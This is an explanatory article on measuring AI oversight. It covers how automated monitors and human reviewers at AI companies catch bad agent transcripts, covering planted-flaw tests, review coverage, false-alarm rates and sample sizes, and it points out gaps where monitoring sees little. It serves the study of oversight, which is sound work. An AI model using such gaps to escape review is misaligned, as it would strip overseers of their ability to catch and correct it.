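If reviewers miss 30% of planted flaws but 60% of the AI system's own, ρ is 2, and their results on the planted flaws make them look much better than they are. Ghanem expects ρ to be above 1 when an AI model checks work from a closely related model, because both are likely to treat the same wrong answer as normal. He also expects human reviewers to have a higher ρ if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. He did not test either prediction. Measuring ρ requires flaws of the system's own that someone has already found, and those may be easier to find.

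### Fifty transcripts out of 100,000

Human reviewers at AI companies see very little of what AI agents do, which limits what they can catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gives figures for Anthropic that cover only its most-used internal platform. Every week, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts, which are records of what AI agents did inside the company. Software filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the total must be roughly 50 to 100 million a week, and people read about one in a million or fewer.

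The chance of catching a bad output is therefore a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{reaches a person}) \times P(\text{person notices} \mid \text{reaches a person})$$

If monitors flag 90% of bad transcripts and readers notice 44% of the bad ones they see, the share of bad transcripts that people catch depends almost entirely on how well the software chooses which flagged transcripts they read. Both percentages are assumptions, since nobody has published either figure for Anthropic.

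| How the 50 transcripts are chosen | Bad transcripts that reach a person | Caught if readers notice 44% | Caught if readers notice everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the 100,000 flagged | 0.045% | 0.02% | 0.045% |
| Filter passes on 10% of the flagged bad ones | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Filter passes on 90% of the flagged bad ones | 81% | 36% | 81% |

If transcripts were chosen for review at random, even perfect readers would catch fewer than one bad transcript in 2,000. Training the readers could more than double the number they catch if a very good filter chose the transcripts. A lineup could measure only how well the readers notice problems, so a company could do very well on one and still catch almost nothing.

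The second probability applies only to the outputs that reach human readers, which may be unusually easy to judge. Suppose that half of all bad transcripts are obvious and half are subtle, and that monitors flag 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that people read every flagged transcript and notice problems at the same two rates. The readers would catch 75% of the bad transcripts they saw, but the company would catch only 45% of all bad transcripts and 9% of the subtle ones.

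Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws anywhere in AI agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They point to airport screening and to clinical laboratories, which must test samples without their staff knowing the results that inspectors expect. Apollo Research has already planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. The report found no comparable public test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its summarizing and human review steps.

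Planting flaws at the start of the process tests the whole system but shows little about how well the readers perform. If people read one transcript in a million, nearly all the planted flaws that escape will be in transcripts nobody read. To measure the readers, a company also has to put some flaws directly into the pile of 50. Together, the two tests would show whether it should improve its filter or its readers.

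Reviewers may also notice a problem too late. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. Delays could be much longer if flags suddenly increased. At 50 transcripts a week, people would need about two years to read 5,000, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

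### Ten thousand flags, 44 of them right

Reviewers also have to put up with false alarms, which take over when errors are rare. Suppose that one AI output in 1,000 is bad and that reviewers perform like the teaching experts, catching 44% of bad outputs and flagging 10% of sound ones. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad and the reviewers flag 44 of them. They also flag 9,990 of the 99,900 sound outputs. The share of flags that are correct is

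$$\frac{44}{44 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.4\%$$

so there are about 227 false alarms for every real error. In the teaching-video study, where errors were common, roughly six in ten objections were correct. The experts did not need to become any worse for the share to fall this far.

Whoever handles the flags would probably stop taking them seriously, and the reviewers would flag fewer outputs. If the reviewers flagged only 1% of sound outputs, about 1.1% of their flags would be correct, but they would catch 12 of the 100 bad outputs.

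That degree of caution may be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{V_{\text{CR}} + C_{\text{FA}}}{V_{\text{H}} + C_{\text{M}}}$$

A reviewer should flag an output if the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad output as from a sound one. *V* is the value of correctly passing a sound output (CR) or catching an error (H), and *C* is the cost of a false alarm (FA) or a miss (M). If all four are equal and one output in 1,000 is bad, β* is 999, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.13 should almost never flag anything.

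If the stakes for errors are 100 times as high as those for sound outputs, β* falls to about 10. This reviewer should then catch about 7% of errors and flag about 0.5% of sound outputs. The best threshold becomes neutral only if the stakes are about 1,000 times as high, with 71% of errors caught and 29% of sound outputs flagged. Reviewers with a low catch rate may therefore be doing what their employer's incentives reward. An employer who wants them to catch more has to accept more false alarms or make the errors easier to see.

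### Fifty-nine catches in a row

A company that wants to show that its reviewers rarely miss anything needs a surprisingly large number of planted errors. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row would be 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance has to be below 5%:

$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

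So the reviewers have to catch all 59 planted items. If they miss even one, they need a longer test, and the number of items required grows quickly as the target becomes stricter.

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed with no misses | Planted errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

A reviewer who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a company that relied on this test would usually be unable to show that such a reviewer meets the 5% standard.

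The errors must also be independent. Fifty-nine summaries with the same kind of wrong number mostly test one skill, and a reviewer who notices the pattern will catch them all. If six reviewers catch ten errors each, the company has 60 catches in a row, but for any one reviewer, ten out of ten rules out only a miss rate above about 26%. The result also covers only planted errors, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

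Keeping planted flaws rare makes the test slow. Suppose a team reads 50 transcripts a week, as at Anthropic. If one in ten contains a planted flaw, the team will see 59 flaws in about 12 weeks. If only one in 1,000 does, that will take more than 22 years. A company that wants an answer within a few months has to make flaws far more common than normal, and its reviewers may become less watchful once the test ends. Airports avoid this problem by never ending the test, so screeners always have planted weapons among the bags they check.
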